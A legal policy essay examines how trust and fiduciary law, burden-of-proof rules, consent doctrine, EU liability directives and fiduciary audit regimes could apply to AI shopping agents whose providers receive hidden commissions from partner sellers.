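Trust lawyers have long disagreed about whether a fiduciary should be allowed to justify a conflicted deal at all. Langbein would allow trustees to do so. In his view, the strict rule against it dates from a time when the court was very bad at finding facts. When the English Court of Chancery settled the rule around 1800, witnesses answered written questions instead of testifying at a trial. Lawyers drafted the questions without knowing what the answers would be, and nobody could ask a follow-up. This was the procedure in use when Lord Eldon feared that courts could not uncover what a trustee knew.

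Modern courts can order parties to produce documents and can hear cross-examination, and trustees have to keep better records and volunteer more information. Langbein also doubts that the old fear of trustees hiding their misconduct is a reason to ignore the merits when a trustee has hidden nothing.

He proposes to keep the presumption but make it rebuttable. The trustee would have to prove that they entered the deal prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. The court would mostly apply an objective test of what a prudent trustee would have done, so it would not have to determine what the trustee was thinking. He would also make trustees who could sensibly have sought a court's approval beforehand pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs.

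Leslie replies that beneficiaries are "relatively poor monitors". Many have no financial experience, and some are children. A shareholder who distrusts a company's directors can sell the shares, but a beneficiary usually cannot leave a trust, and trustees face no stock market scrutiny. She therefore thinks a fairness defence borrowed from company law would encourage more self-dealing. It would also blur a simple moral rule that trustees can easily understand. She is not persuaded that the strict rule prevents many good deals, because a trustee who finds one can ask the beneficiaries or a court for permission.

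Langbein's view has had more success with human agents than with trustees. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law for people who manage someone else's affairs under a formal written authority. Under the Act, as quoted by JD Supra, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest "is not liable solely because the agent also benefits". Stanford HAI's proposal for AI agents also refers to users' "best interests".

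Leslie's argument about monitoring is even stronger for AI agents, because the user in the $450 purchase sees only a confirmation. Her argument about permission is much weaker, because no court could approve millions of small purchases in advance. A strict rule would therefore prevent many harmless ones. Users can also switch providers more easily than beneficiaries can replace a trustee, but they have little reason to if they never learn about the commission.

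Langbein's confidence in records would be misplaced if a provider's log showed only what the agent bought. But he accepts that poor records would make it harder for a trustee to rebut the presumption. A provider that cannot produce records of the offers its agent saw should therefore lose, just as a trustee with missing accounts does. With that rule in place, his proposal seems the better model for most AI purchases.

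A best-interest test would also make the agent's reasons less important. If the agent saw identical items with the same delivery terms at $450 and $425, paying $450 was not in the user's best interest, whatever caused the choice. If the $425 seller needed three weeks to deliver, the provider could probably justify paying more. If the rule instead required proof that the conflict had no effect, the provider might rely on a re-run of the agent's decision with the commission removed.

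### Own products, referral fees and sponsored advice

Suppose a shopping agent orders its provider's own brand of headphones without asking the user. This is very close to a trustee selling their own property to the trust, and the strict rule would let the user undo the purchase. If the agent only recommends the headphones and the user clicks "buy", the fair-dealing rule fits better. The provider would then have to show that the price was fair and that it told the user who made the headphones and what else was available.

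Banks have already persuaded American legislatures to relax the strict rule for their own products. Leslie found that most states let a bank trustee invest trust money in mutual funds run by the bank or its affiliates. Many states also let the bank collect fees both as trustee and from the fund. New York, Maine and Oklahoma made trustees choose between the two fees, while some other states required them only to tell the beneficiaries. A rule like New York's would stop a provider that charges a subscription from also keeping the profit when its agent picks the provider's own product.

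The commission in the $450 purchase is a referral fee, so the seller is a separate company. The Uniform Trust Code's rule for deals with connected businesses fits this case reasonably well, and it would require the provider to prove that the fee did not affect the purchase. Reversing the sale could be unfair to an innocent seller, and the code protects people who deal with a trustee in good faith. A seller that paid for preferential treatment would struggle to claim that protection.

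When an agent makes a sponsored recommendation, the user still makes the final decision. The law of undue influence addresses this situation, but a court would first have to find that users place enough trust in the agent. A sponsored flight at twice the price of the alternative, like those in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, clearly calls for an explanation, but an extra $25 on a $450 item might not. Given the bookshop results, a "Sponsored" label would not prove that the user decided freely.

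### A presumption needs a visible trigger

Each of these rules depends on the claimant knowing about the conflict. A trustee who buys a trust's house may appear on the public land register. Large American pension plans must file public annual reports naming the companies they pay $5,000 or more, so employees like Cornell's can identify a prohibited transaction before they sue. The user in the $450 purchase knows who the seller was, but not that the seller paid the provider.

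This is also why courts cannot simply copy *Cunningham*. Under the ruling, a claimant does not have to know whether the defendant has an excuse, but must still know who the defendant dealt with and how the two are connected.

A compulsory register of commercial ties could supply the missing fact. Each provider would list the companies it owned and every seller that paid it or an affiliate, with the type of payment, the rate and the dates. The AI AGENT Act draft also includes a register of providers, but its purpose is to establish which agents platforms should admit.

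One precedent is Open Payments, a public US database in which drug and device companies report their payments to doctors. A register for AI agents could require both providers and larger sellers to report payments, so a provider that left one out would risk exposure. A provider could still hide payments if the seller colluded or was too small to be required to report.

Few users would look up a seller before buying headphones, but a consumer organisation, a bank or a rival agent could automatically check users' order confirmations against the register. If exact commission rates were too sensitive to publish, the register could give a range, with the exact figure disclosed only in the user's own account.

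The register would flag many purchases. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 10 million purchases a year, that 40% of them are from sellers with ties to its provider, and that the agent passes over a cheaper identical offer in 5% of those tied purchases. The register would flag 4 million purchases, of which 200,000 were bad for the user. A tie alone would then be weak evidence of disloyalty. Any provider with many partners would have the same problem.

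Etridge suggests a better trigger, because it requires a suspicious transaction as well as a relationship of trust. The law could require the user, or an organisation acting for many users, to show both a registered tie and a cheaper offer for the same item at about the same time. A price-tracking service could often supply evidence of the cheaper offer. Once both were shown, the provider would have to explain the purchase from its own records.

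The AI AGENT Act draft puts more of the burden on the complaining party. Senator Mark Warner's office promises a "duty of loyalty" in its one-page summary, but the draft's conflict clause forbids only conduct that benefits the agent to the user's detriment. Under a presumption of breach, the $20 commission would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the provider. Under the draft's clause, the FTC would have to prove both the benefit and the detriment, and it could not prove the detriment without knowing about the $425 offer. It could instead rely on the draft's bans on causing foreseeable harm and departing from the user's reasonable expectations, but neither would shift the burden.

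### Consent in the terms of service

A provider would probably respond to any of these rules by adding a sentence such as "we may receive commissions from partners" to its terms of service. Unless a statute bans such waivers, as the draft AI AGENT Act would, its effect depends on how much the user knew when they agreed.

Courts have been suspicious of broad consent clauses that the fiduciary wrote. Leslie describes In re Anneke, a 1949 Minnesota Supreme Court decision. The trust company's lawyer had drafted a trust deed that gave the company wide discretion over investments and allowed its bond department to earn its usual commissions and profits. For more than twenty years, the company bought bonds slightly below face value and sold them to the trust at face value. It sent reports every six months, but they listed a seller with a different name and did not make clear that this seller was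 part of the same business.

The court made the company pay for the losses on the bonds. It said that if the lawyer had wanted to permit self-dealing, the deed could have done so in "clear and unmistakable language". An order confirmation that names a partner seller without mentioning the partnership has the same defect as those reports.

In the English case of Hurstanger v Wilson (2007), a lender told two borrowers in its paperwork that it paid commissions to brokers "in certain circumstances". It had paid their broker £240. The Court of Appeal held that the borrowers had not given informed consent, because nobody had told them that there would be a commission on their own loan or how large it would be. The lender had to pay them the £240. The sentence in the provider's terms of service is no more specific than the lender's.

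General consent can sometimes be valid, however. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can approve either a single transaction or a specified type of transaction that they can reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the agency. The human agent must still act in good faith, disclose the relevant facts and deal fairly with the principal. A user might validly agree that a provider can keep commissions of up to 5% from electronics shops when no identical offer is cheaper, but that consent would not cover the $450 purchase.

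Leslie would enforce narrow waivers when the person who agreed to them understood their practical effect. An AI agent can meet that standard more easily than a trustee in one respect, because it can ask the user a question in seconds. Before buying the headphones, it could tell the user that its provider makes them and show the best alternative. But a user asked about every purchase would soon stop reading the questions or stop using the agent.

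### Thousands of commercial ties

The strict rule would be hard to apply to a provider with thousands of partners. In the example with 10 million purchases, users could undo 4 million, even though the agent had not passed over a cheaper identical offer in 3.8 million of those. A user who paid $450 and saw the item at $380 a month later could return it for a full refund, even if $450 had been the best price on the day of purchase. Providers would either give up commissions or charge every user to cover the refunds.

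A rebuttable presumption seems much more practical. If the provider kept its search results, software could clear most of the 3.8 million purchases without a hearing. The 200,000 bad purchases would remain, costing users $5 million at $25 each. A court or regulator could examine them together, but users would still have to show which losses the breach caused.

The strict rule would still be useful for ties that a provider leaves off the register. The provider could then lose the chance to argue that the purchase was fair. This would give it a reason to register even small partners, without punishing providers that disclose their ties and choose well. The same treatment would suit an agent that buys its provider's own product without the user's permission, since it could easily have asked.

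Rebuttal would be hardest when the products differ. An agent might book a partner hotel at $210 when another hotel nearby costs $190 but has worse reviews and a later check-in. A price tracker cannot establish which was better for the user. The provider would need a record, made at the time, of what the user cared about and how the agent compared the two hotels. Without that record, the provider would lose because it bears the burden of proof, even though many users would have picked the same hotel.

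## Who must prove that a breach caused the loss

Suppose the user in the $450 purchase obtains the system prompt and finds a line telling the agent to prefer partner sellers. If the provider is a fiduciary, that line is strong evidence of a breach. But a user who wants the $25 back must also address loss causation, meaning whether the breach caused the loss. The provider may reply that the agent would have paid $450 anyway, perhaps because that offer came first in the search results. Courts disagree about who must prove what the agent would have done without the line.

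### The trust-law rule

Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a beneficiary must prove a breach and a "related loss". The trustee then has to pay unless the trustee proves that the loss would have happened without the breach.

The lawyer David Tracey and colleagues defend the rule in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear a case about Home Depot's retirement plan. They point out that courts distrust fiduciaries who break their duties and then argue that the breach made no difference. They also rely on the fiduciary's better information, as the majority in Rukhadze did.

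A user with the burden of proof would have to show that the agent would have paid $425 without the line about partners. They would need the model, its settings and that day's search results, all of which the provider or its host controls. If the host has retired the model, nobody can repeat the purchase, and the user loses. Under the trust-law rule, the user only has to show the line and the $425 offer for an identical item. The provider then has to prove that the agent would have passed over that offer even without the line, and loses if nobody can repeat the purchase.

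The loss must still be connected to the breach. If a courier crushed the parcel after the breach, the preference for partner sellers would not explain the user's loss.

English law has a similar rule for fiduciaries who take property. According to Casemine, the UK Supreme Court confirmed in Mitchell v Al Jaber (2025) that a fiduciary who claims the taking caused no loss must prove it. The fiduciary also has little scope to rely on later events that they took part in or profited from. The rule may not help the user much, because the user authorised any price under $500 and a court might not regard the $450 as taken.

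### Tatum and Brotherston

American judges have argued about the trust-law rule mostly in pension cases. Under ERISA, the pensions law that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Cunningham*, fiduciaries must repay losses "resulting from" a breach. The statute does not assign the burden of proving that a breach caused a loss, and the regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have assigned it differently.

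In Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee (2014), the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had removed shares of Nabisco, its former sister company, from its employees' retirement plan. It sold them at a low price after very little investigation, and they later rose sharply. The trial judge found a breach but excused the company because a prudent fiduciary *could* have sold the shares. The Fourth Circuit disagreed and put the burden on the company to prove that a prudent fiduciary probably *would* have sold them.

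The company still won. The trial judge reexamined the evidence and decided that a prudent fiduciary would have sold at that time, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that decision in 2017. A fiduciary with good evidence can therefore win even when it bears the burden of proof and must meet the stricter test.

Brotherston v. Putnam Investments (2018) is closer to the shopping agent's case, because Putnam had filled its own employees' plan with its own funds. The First Circuit held that the employees could show a loss by comparison with index funds. The court saw little sense in making employees guess what a fiduciary would have done, "only to be told 'guess again,'" so it held that if they proved both a loss and a breach, Putnam would have to prove that the breach had not caused the loss.

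The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* lists five circuits that shift the burden (the First, Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth) and two that refuse (the Tenth and Eleventh). The Sixth, Seventh and Ninth have required employees to plead or prove some causal link without directly considering whether the burden shifts. The Eleventh Circuit counts differently because it thinks the Second Circuit has endorsed both approaches.

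### Pizarro v. Home Depot

In Pizarro v. Home Depot, employees sued over the company's retirement plan, which had about 230,000 members and $9.1 billion in assets at the end of 2019. They complained that Home Depot had let financial advisers charge too much and had kept four poor investment funds. The trial judge thought a court might find that Home Depot had monitored the fees and three of the funds carelessly, but ended the case without a trial because the employees could not show that better monitoring would have changed the outcome.

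The Eleventh Circuit upheld that decision in August 2024. Judge Grant relied mainly on the court's earlier case law and on the general rule that claimants must prove each element of their claims. She accepted that some authorities on trust law shift the burden to the trustee, partly because trustees have better information. But Congress had already required pension fiduciaries to report extensively to members and the public, and in her view it had chosen to address the imbalance that way rather than by shifting the burden.

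The employees therefore had to show that no prudent fiduciary would have made Home Depot's choices. They identified cheaper advisers, but the main adviser was the most popular choice among similar plans, and its service already worked with Home Depot's record-keeping system. Home Depot's fees in dollars per member were lower than those of 96% of the adviser's other plans. Judge Grant considered a few years of poor returns weak evidence against funds that people hold for decades.

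She also criticised the "would have" test in Tatum. Suppose a fiduciary has three sensible options, A, B and C, and carelessly picks A. She thought that under Tatum the fiduciary would have to prove that every prudent fiduciary would have picked A, and so would be liable for a good choice. This overstates the test, under which the fiduciary must prove only that a prudent fiduciary would probably have picked A. But if the three options are equally attractive, the chance that a prudent fiduciary would have picked A is only one in three, so the careless fiduciary would still lose.

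The "could have" test is too generous to providers in cases of disloyalty. In the earlier hotel example, a loyal agent could have booked either the partner hotel at $210 or its cheaper, less well-reviewed neighbour at $190, so the provider would escape liability for the loss even if a hidden payment had determined the choice. A provider could sell preferential treatment without being liable for the resulting loss whenever the choice was defensible. The court in Pizarro did not address this problem because the claims before it were about prudence. The employees also alleged that the adviser had paid a kickback to the plan's record-keeper, but they raised this too late for the court to consider.

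The federal government changed sides while the employees were seeking a Supreme Court hearing. According to Mondaq's *Circuit Split Deepens With Home Depot's 11th Circuit ERISA Win*, the Department of Labor had supported burden shifting in the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 December 2025, the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, urged the justices to hear the case but leave the burden on employees. Mayer Brown's *US Solicitor General Supports Plan Sponsors on Key ERISA Legal Questions* calls this a common-sense reading of ERISA. The Solicitor General argued that trust law had no settled rule on who bears the burden. He also warned that lawsuits over excessive pension fees had increased sixfold between 2016 and 2022, and that shifting the burden would help weak claims reach trial or settlement.

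In its *Supplemental Brief for Respondents*, filed two weeks later, Home Depot urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, arguing that it would win under either rule because its choices were reasonable. It also argued that the burden of proof rarely matters, since judges seldom find the evidence evenly balanced. The Solicitor General agreed that such ties are rare, but argued that the burden also determines who must come forward with evidence. That seems especially important for AI agents, because the provider has most of the evidence and may delete it.

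The employees dropped their lawsuit in January 2026, days before the justices were due to decide whether to hear it, as Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot ERISA Loss Causation Case Dropped Without SCOTUS Look* (2026) reports. The case therefore did not settle the split.

### Whether disclosure can replace burden shifting

Judge Grant's argument suggests that a law could leave the burden of proof on users while requiring AI providers to disclose more. Whether that would be fair depends on what the providers disclose.

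The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* points out that trustees must also keep records and inform beneficiaries, yet trust law shifts the burden of proof. It adds that pension disclosures record what a fiduciary did, not what it would have done if it had acted properly. Likewise, a full account of the $450 purchase would not show whether the line about partners changed the agent's choice.

The user needs some disclosure before the burden of proof can shift, just as a presumption of breach needs a visible conflict. Unless the user can see the system prompt and the $425 offer, they cannot prove a breach and a related loss, so the burden never shifts.

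Disclosing the right model and records could replace burden shifting. With them, an expert can run a shopping agent again without the line about partners, whereas nobody can rerun a pension committee's meeting. If the user, or an auditor acting for many users, could do this at reasonable cost, it would be much fairer to make the user prove causation, because the provider would no longer have a large advantage in finding out what would have happened.

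Shopping agents are far from meeting that condition. Their providers don't file public reports comparable to those of pension plans, and the draft AI AGENT Act requires records only of an agent's actions. So even on Judge Grant's reasoning, there is a good case for shifting the burden for now. A legislature could restore the ordinary burden for providers that keep enough information about each purchase for an independent expert to repeat it.

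### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union uses both disclosure and presumptions for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies first put on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The 1985 directive still covers products put on sale before then, but an update that substantially modifies an AI agent can bring it under the new rules.

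A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an easily understood form.

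Article 10 then lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in five situations.

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
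| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its purpose, give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. In another example, a product breaks a mandatory rule because it cannot log its operation as the law requires. A third example is a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation, which may be excessively difficult. The claimant does not have to explain those workings to establish that difficulty.

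The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the product was safe or that something else caused the damage. It can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult. The recitals describe the last presumption in the table as a way to avoid reversing the burden of proof. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, whereas a beneficiary under the trust-law rule only has to show a breach and a related loss.

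None of this would help the user recover the $25. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, though property also used privately is still covered. The overpayment is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from one of these kinds of damage, and such loss does not trigger liability.

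The definition of a defect creates a second obstacle. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that pays $25 too much is disloyal but not unsafe. If the agent deleted the user's family photos while tidying an online account, the user might have a claim, because losing personal data counts as damage and the deletion could be an obvious malfunction. The directive leaves contract claims and other national remedies open, but its presumptions do not apply to them.

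A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have come closer. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims outside contract. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. For systems that were not high-risk, such as a shopping agent, this presumption would have applied only when the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

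That presumption concerned the link that is hard to prove in the $450 purchase, between the line in the system prompt and the agent's choice. The user would first have had to prove that the provider was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the choice. They would also have needed a national law that compensates pure economic loss outside contract, which many European countries restrict. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it.

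### Hidden commissions on car loans

British consumer-credit law has a simpler rule that does cover small financial losses. Under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a court can intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. If the borrower alleges unfairness, "it is for the creditor to prove to the contrary". Gough Square Chambers (2019) traces this kind of reversed burden to the Moneylenders Act 1927. If the court finds the relationship unfair, its remedies include ordering the lender to repay money, as RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* explains.

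The rule played a part in the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), which concerned three sets of customers who bought cars on credit. The dealers arranged the loans and received commissions from the lenders, but told the customers either nothing about the commissions or only that one might be payable. The customers argued that the dealers were fiduciaries and that the commissions were bribes or secret profits.

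The Court rejected those arguments. Everyone could see that a dealer wanted to sell a car at a profit, and offering to find a suitable loan was not a promise to give up that interest. Because the dealers were not fiduciaries, the lenders were not liable for bribery either. A shopping agent's provider would certainly try to use this reasoning, but would find it harder because it has no car to sell and offers to buy on the user's behalf.

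One customer, Mr Johnson, won under section 140A. His lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the loan and 55% of the total charge for credit. The dealer had also given the lender first refusal on its customers' loans, but Johnson's paperwork implied that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders to suit his needs. Johnson had not read the documents, but the Court noted that he was commercially unsophisticated and that the important statements were not prominent. It ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest.

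Johnson did not have to prove that he would have found a cheaper loan elsewhere. The Court looked at the fairness of the relationship and awarded him the commission, so it did not have to decide what would have happened otherwise. The reversed burden does not seem to have decided the case, since most of the important facts were in the documents.

A similar rule for AI agents would let the user in the $450 purchase allege unfairness and require the provider to disprove it. The provider might succeed, because the Court held that failing to disclose a commission does not necessarily make a relationship unfair, and the size of the commission in Johnson's case counted strongly in his favour. The $20 commission is less than 5% of the price, although it is 80% of what the user overpaid. The user's best evidence would be the false impression that the agent was choosing freely between sellers, which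 is similar to the impression Johnson's paperwork gave him.

### When the agent might have chosen differently

The trust-law rule assumes that there is an answer to what would have happened without the breach. There may not be one for an AI agent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An agent that repeats the same task with the same offers can therefore buy from a different seller.

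Suppose that, over many runs, the agent picks the $450 offer 90% of the time with the line about partners and 30% of the time without it. Among 10,000 users, 9,000 would overpay by $25, compared with 3,000 if the provider had left the line out. The line therefore causes 6,000 overpayments, totaling $150,000, but nobody can say which of the 9,000 users would have avoided overpaying without it.

Under the usual more-likely-than-not standard, courts award either the whole loss or nothing. If the line never steers the agent away from the partner, each of the 9,000 users had a one-in-three chance of overpaying without it. The provider would therefore fail to prove its defence against any of them and would owe $225,000. If the agent picked the $450 offer 60% of the time without the line, that chance would rise to two in three and the provider would owe nothing, even though the line had caused 3,000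 overpayments.

| How often the agent pays $450 without the line | Loss the line causes | Award if courts decide all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| 60% | $75,000 | $0 |
| Nobody can find out | Unknown | $225,000 if the provider has the burden, $0 if users do |

The burden of proof changes the result only in the last row. When repeated runs provide good evidence, both rules give the same answer, which can be a poor one. In this example, the provider wins if the agent pays $450 in more than 45% of runs without the line, because 90% of users overpaid with it and 45% is half of that. A result of 48% would therefore be enough to prove the defence, though it is easy to misread as a failure because it is below 50%.

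A court could instead award the share of the loss that the line caused. English judges have sometimes done something similar for lost chances. In Chaplin v Hicks (1911), a finalist in a beauty contest missed her interview because the organiser had not given her proper notice. She received damages for the lost chance of winning, although she could not prove she would have won. In a claim for all 9,000 users, they would together receive the $150,000 that the line cost them, or about $16.67 each.

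Randomness makes the "could have" test nearly useless if a court applies it to the agent's own behaviour. If an agent picked the partner in just one of 100 runs without the line, it "could have" paid $450 without the line, so the provider would win.

It is odd to let a provider defend a disloyal purchase by showing that its agent often overpays without encouragement. In the pension cases, courts avoid this by asking what a hypothetical prudent fiduciary would have done. A careful, loyal buyer who saw identical items with the same delivery terms would pay $425 every time. Under that test, the provider would owe each of the 9,000 users $25, and nobody would need to rerun the agent. The 3,000 overpayments that the line did not cause would have come from the agent's carelessness, which is a poor excuse for a provider that also owes a duty of care.

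The test is less useful for the two hotels, because a careful and loyal agent might book either. Repeated runs would be the best evidence of how much the hidden payment affected the choice, and an award in proportion to that effect seems fairer than all or nothing. The court would also have to decide what to remove from those runs. If the provider deleted a line in the system prompt that favored partner hotels but kept a search tool that ranked them first, the agent might make the same bookings as before. That result would show only that the line was not needed to produce those bookings.

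## Audits and certification: human fiduciaries and AI systems compared

Each remedy discussed so far begins when a user, or someone acting for users, demands an account or brings a claim. An audit requires neither, so it could protect the many users who suspect nothing. Regulators and courts have audited some human fiduciaries in this way for decades and have published their findings. Laws on AI audits are much newer, and most of them cover a company's systems or paperwork rather than what a system did for a particular person.

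### Random audits of lawyers in New Jersey

Lawyers often hold money for clients, such as the deposit on a house, in trust accounts that the clients cannot inspect. At any time, New Jersey's lawyers hold almost $3 billion in the main type of trust account alone. The state's Supreme Court has sent auditors to randomly chosen law firms since July 1981. Eight other states had random audits in 2024, and Iowa's are the oldest, dating from 1973.

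According to the New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics' *Annual Report 2024*, a staff of six completed 744 audits that year. The state had 13,853 law firms, so a firm can expect an audit about once every 19 years. A computer generates random four-digit numbers and matches them to the last four digits of firms' telephone numbers, skipping any firm audited in the past five years. A selected firm gets two to four weeks' notice. The auditor interviews the responsible lawyer, tests the records (usually within a day), and leaves a list of deficiencies. The firm then has 45 days to explain how it has corrected them.

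The auditors closed 699 of the 2024 cases and referred 45 for disciplinary investigation. Random audits led to discipline for 16 lawyers that year, three of whom lost their licences. Since 1981, random audits alone have exposed serious financial misconduct by 286 lawyers, of whom the court disbarred 116 and suspended 26. The office says 1.5% of its audits have found serious violations. That figure is probably a minimum, because two weeks is long enough for some lawyers to put back money they have taken.

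The office believes that the audits deter theft, which is plausible, but admits that it cannot measure the effect. By the formula in the section on detection odds, if an audit always uncovered a theft, a one-in-19 chance of an audit would require a sanction of about 19 times the year's gain to deter theft. Disbarment can easily cost a lawyer that much. A provider that only had to hand back its commissions would face a much smaller sanction.

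New Jersey also requires banks to report any overdraft on a lawyer's trust account. The New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics received 184 such reports in 2024. It investigated 53 and closed the other 131 after the lawyers gave reasonable explanations. Overdraft reports led to discipline for 14 lawyers that year. Random audits led to discipline for slightly more lawyers, but from four times as many cases. The comparison is rough, since discipline often comes a year or more after the first report. But banks are a good source of warnings because they have no reason to hide a lawyer's overdraft. A price-tracking service could similarly report when shopping agents buy above the going price. Random audits would still be necessary to find misconduct that triggers no warning.

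### Court audits of conservators in Minnesota

A conservator manages the money of an adult who can no longer do so. Minnesota's courts used to receive conservators' accounts on paper, sometimes with boxes of receipts, and staff in some counties checked little more than the arithmetic. One professional conservator exploited clients in one county and lost her cases there, but continued elsewhere because the counties did not share information.

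Boyko's *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* describes the central audit team that Minnesota's courts set up in 2012. By 2016 the team had ten auditors, three of them part-time. Conservators must enter every transaction in the state's software, and the auditors compare the entries with bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices and tax returns. An audit takes eight hours on average, though a messy account can take more than 40. The Minnesota Judicial Branch now audits every conservator's first annual account, later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals, and any account that a court refers. A new conservator therefore knows to expect an audit, whereas a New Jersey lawyer may never have one.

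Between January and October 2016, 17% of audits found no problems and 48% found minor ones. Another 23% found several accounting errors but no sign that money was missing. The remaining 12% raised concerns such as possible losses, loans to the conservator or spending that did not benefit the protected person. In one case, a conservator bought a pickup truck with expensive accessories for a nursing-home resident with no driving licence. Some conservators had forged invoices, so auditors have good reason to get evidence from banks as well as from the person they are auditing.

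The 12% covers concerns that auditors raised before a judge had heard the conservator's explanation, so it is not comparable with New Jersey's 1.5%. The judge can then remove the conservator, order repayment or refer the case to a prosecutor. The courts' response was uneven. The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* includes a study of 139 audits from 2012 to 2015 that had received the most serious rating. Only 31 led to a criminal charge, a finding of loss, an order to repay or an actual repayment, which were the outcomes the researchers counted as exploitation.

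Some of the other conservators had made honest mistakes or kept poor records. But in 22 cases the protected person died before the hearing or soon after it, and the court closed the case without finding a loss. In 11 cases the person was still alive and the court never scheduled a hearing. Only one conservator was convicted of financial exploitation. The cases went to 61 different judges, who, outside the two counties with specialist probate judges, had to fit them around criminal, civil and family work. An auditor's report does little for the beneficiary unless someone has the time and the duty to act on it.

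Minnesota's supervision is much looser for guardians, who decide where a person lives and what medical care the person gets. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) found that the courts mostly wait for someone to report a problem. One judicial officer tells people at hearings that the court assumes "everything is fine" unless it learns otherwise. A former guardian and conservator told the evaluators that manipulating the reports to the court would have been easy. People can complain to a central office, but according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch, that office cannot remove or discipline anyone.

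Part of the difference is that an auditor can check a payment against a bank statement, but no document proves that a guardian chose the right nursing home. Even sound accounts give an auditor limited information. The Star Tribune reports that auditors found only minor problems in the finances of Patricia Heinrich, a wealthy woman whose five children were fighting bitterly over her assets. In the $450 purchase, an auditor can check the payment as easily as a conservator's cheque. The choice of seller is harder to check, like the choice of nursing home, unless the auditor can also see the $425 offer.

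### The EU's two kinds of audit

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied official standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through whatever assessment the law already requires for the product.

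Notified bodies, organisations that governments have approved to inspect products, carry out outside assessments. A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the Act can see all the data the provider used for training and testing. It can examine the model itself only if other methods have failed. Its certificate lasts up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

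None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even if a shopping agent counted as high-risk, its provider would normally assess its own compliance. The requirements cover matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, but they include no test of whether the agent passed over a better price to benefit the provider.

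Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates which services are very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting the Act's obligations, which include labelling advertisements and explaining how it ranks what users see. The auditor is entitled to all relevant data, access to the premises and answers to its questions.

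The Act tries to protect the auditor's independence. An auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The company must later publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it must establish the violation itself. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation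 it had opened almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

If a shopping agent were part of a designated platform, an Article 37 auditor might notice that the platform had failed to label paid recommendations, but would not have to find out what each user lost because of them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a warning for anyone who wants to make AI audits compulsory. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose among job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. The calculation needs only data on results, so the auditor does not have to see the tool's code or instructions.

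This law sets no passing score for the audit, so an employer may publish very unequal selection rates and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. An employer that skips the audit or the required notices can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day without an audit counts as a separate violation.

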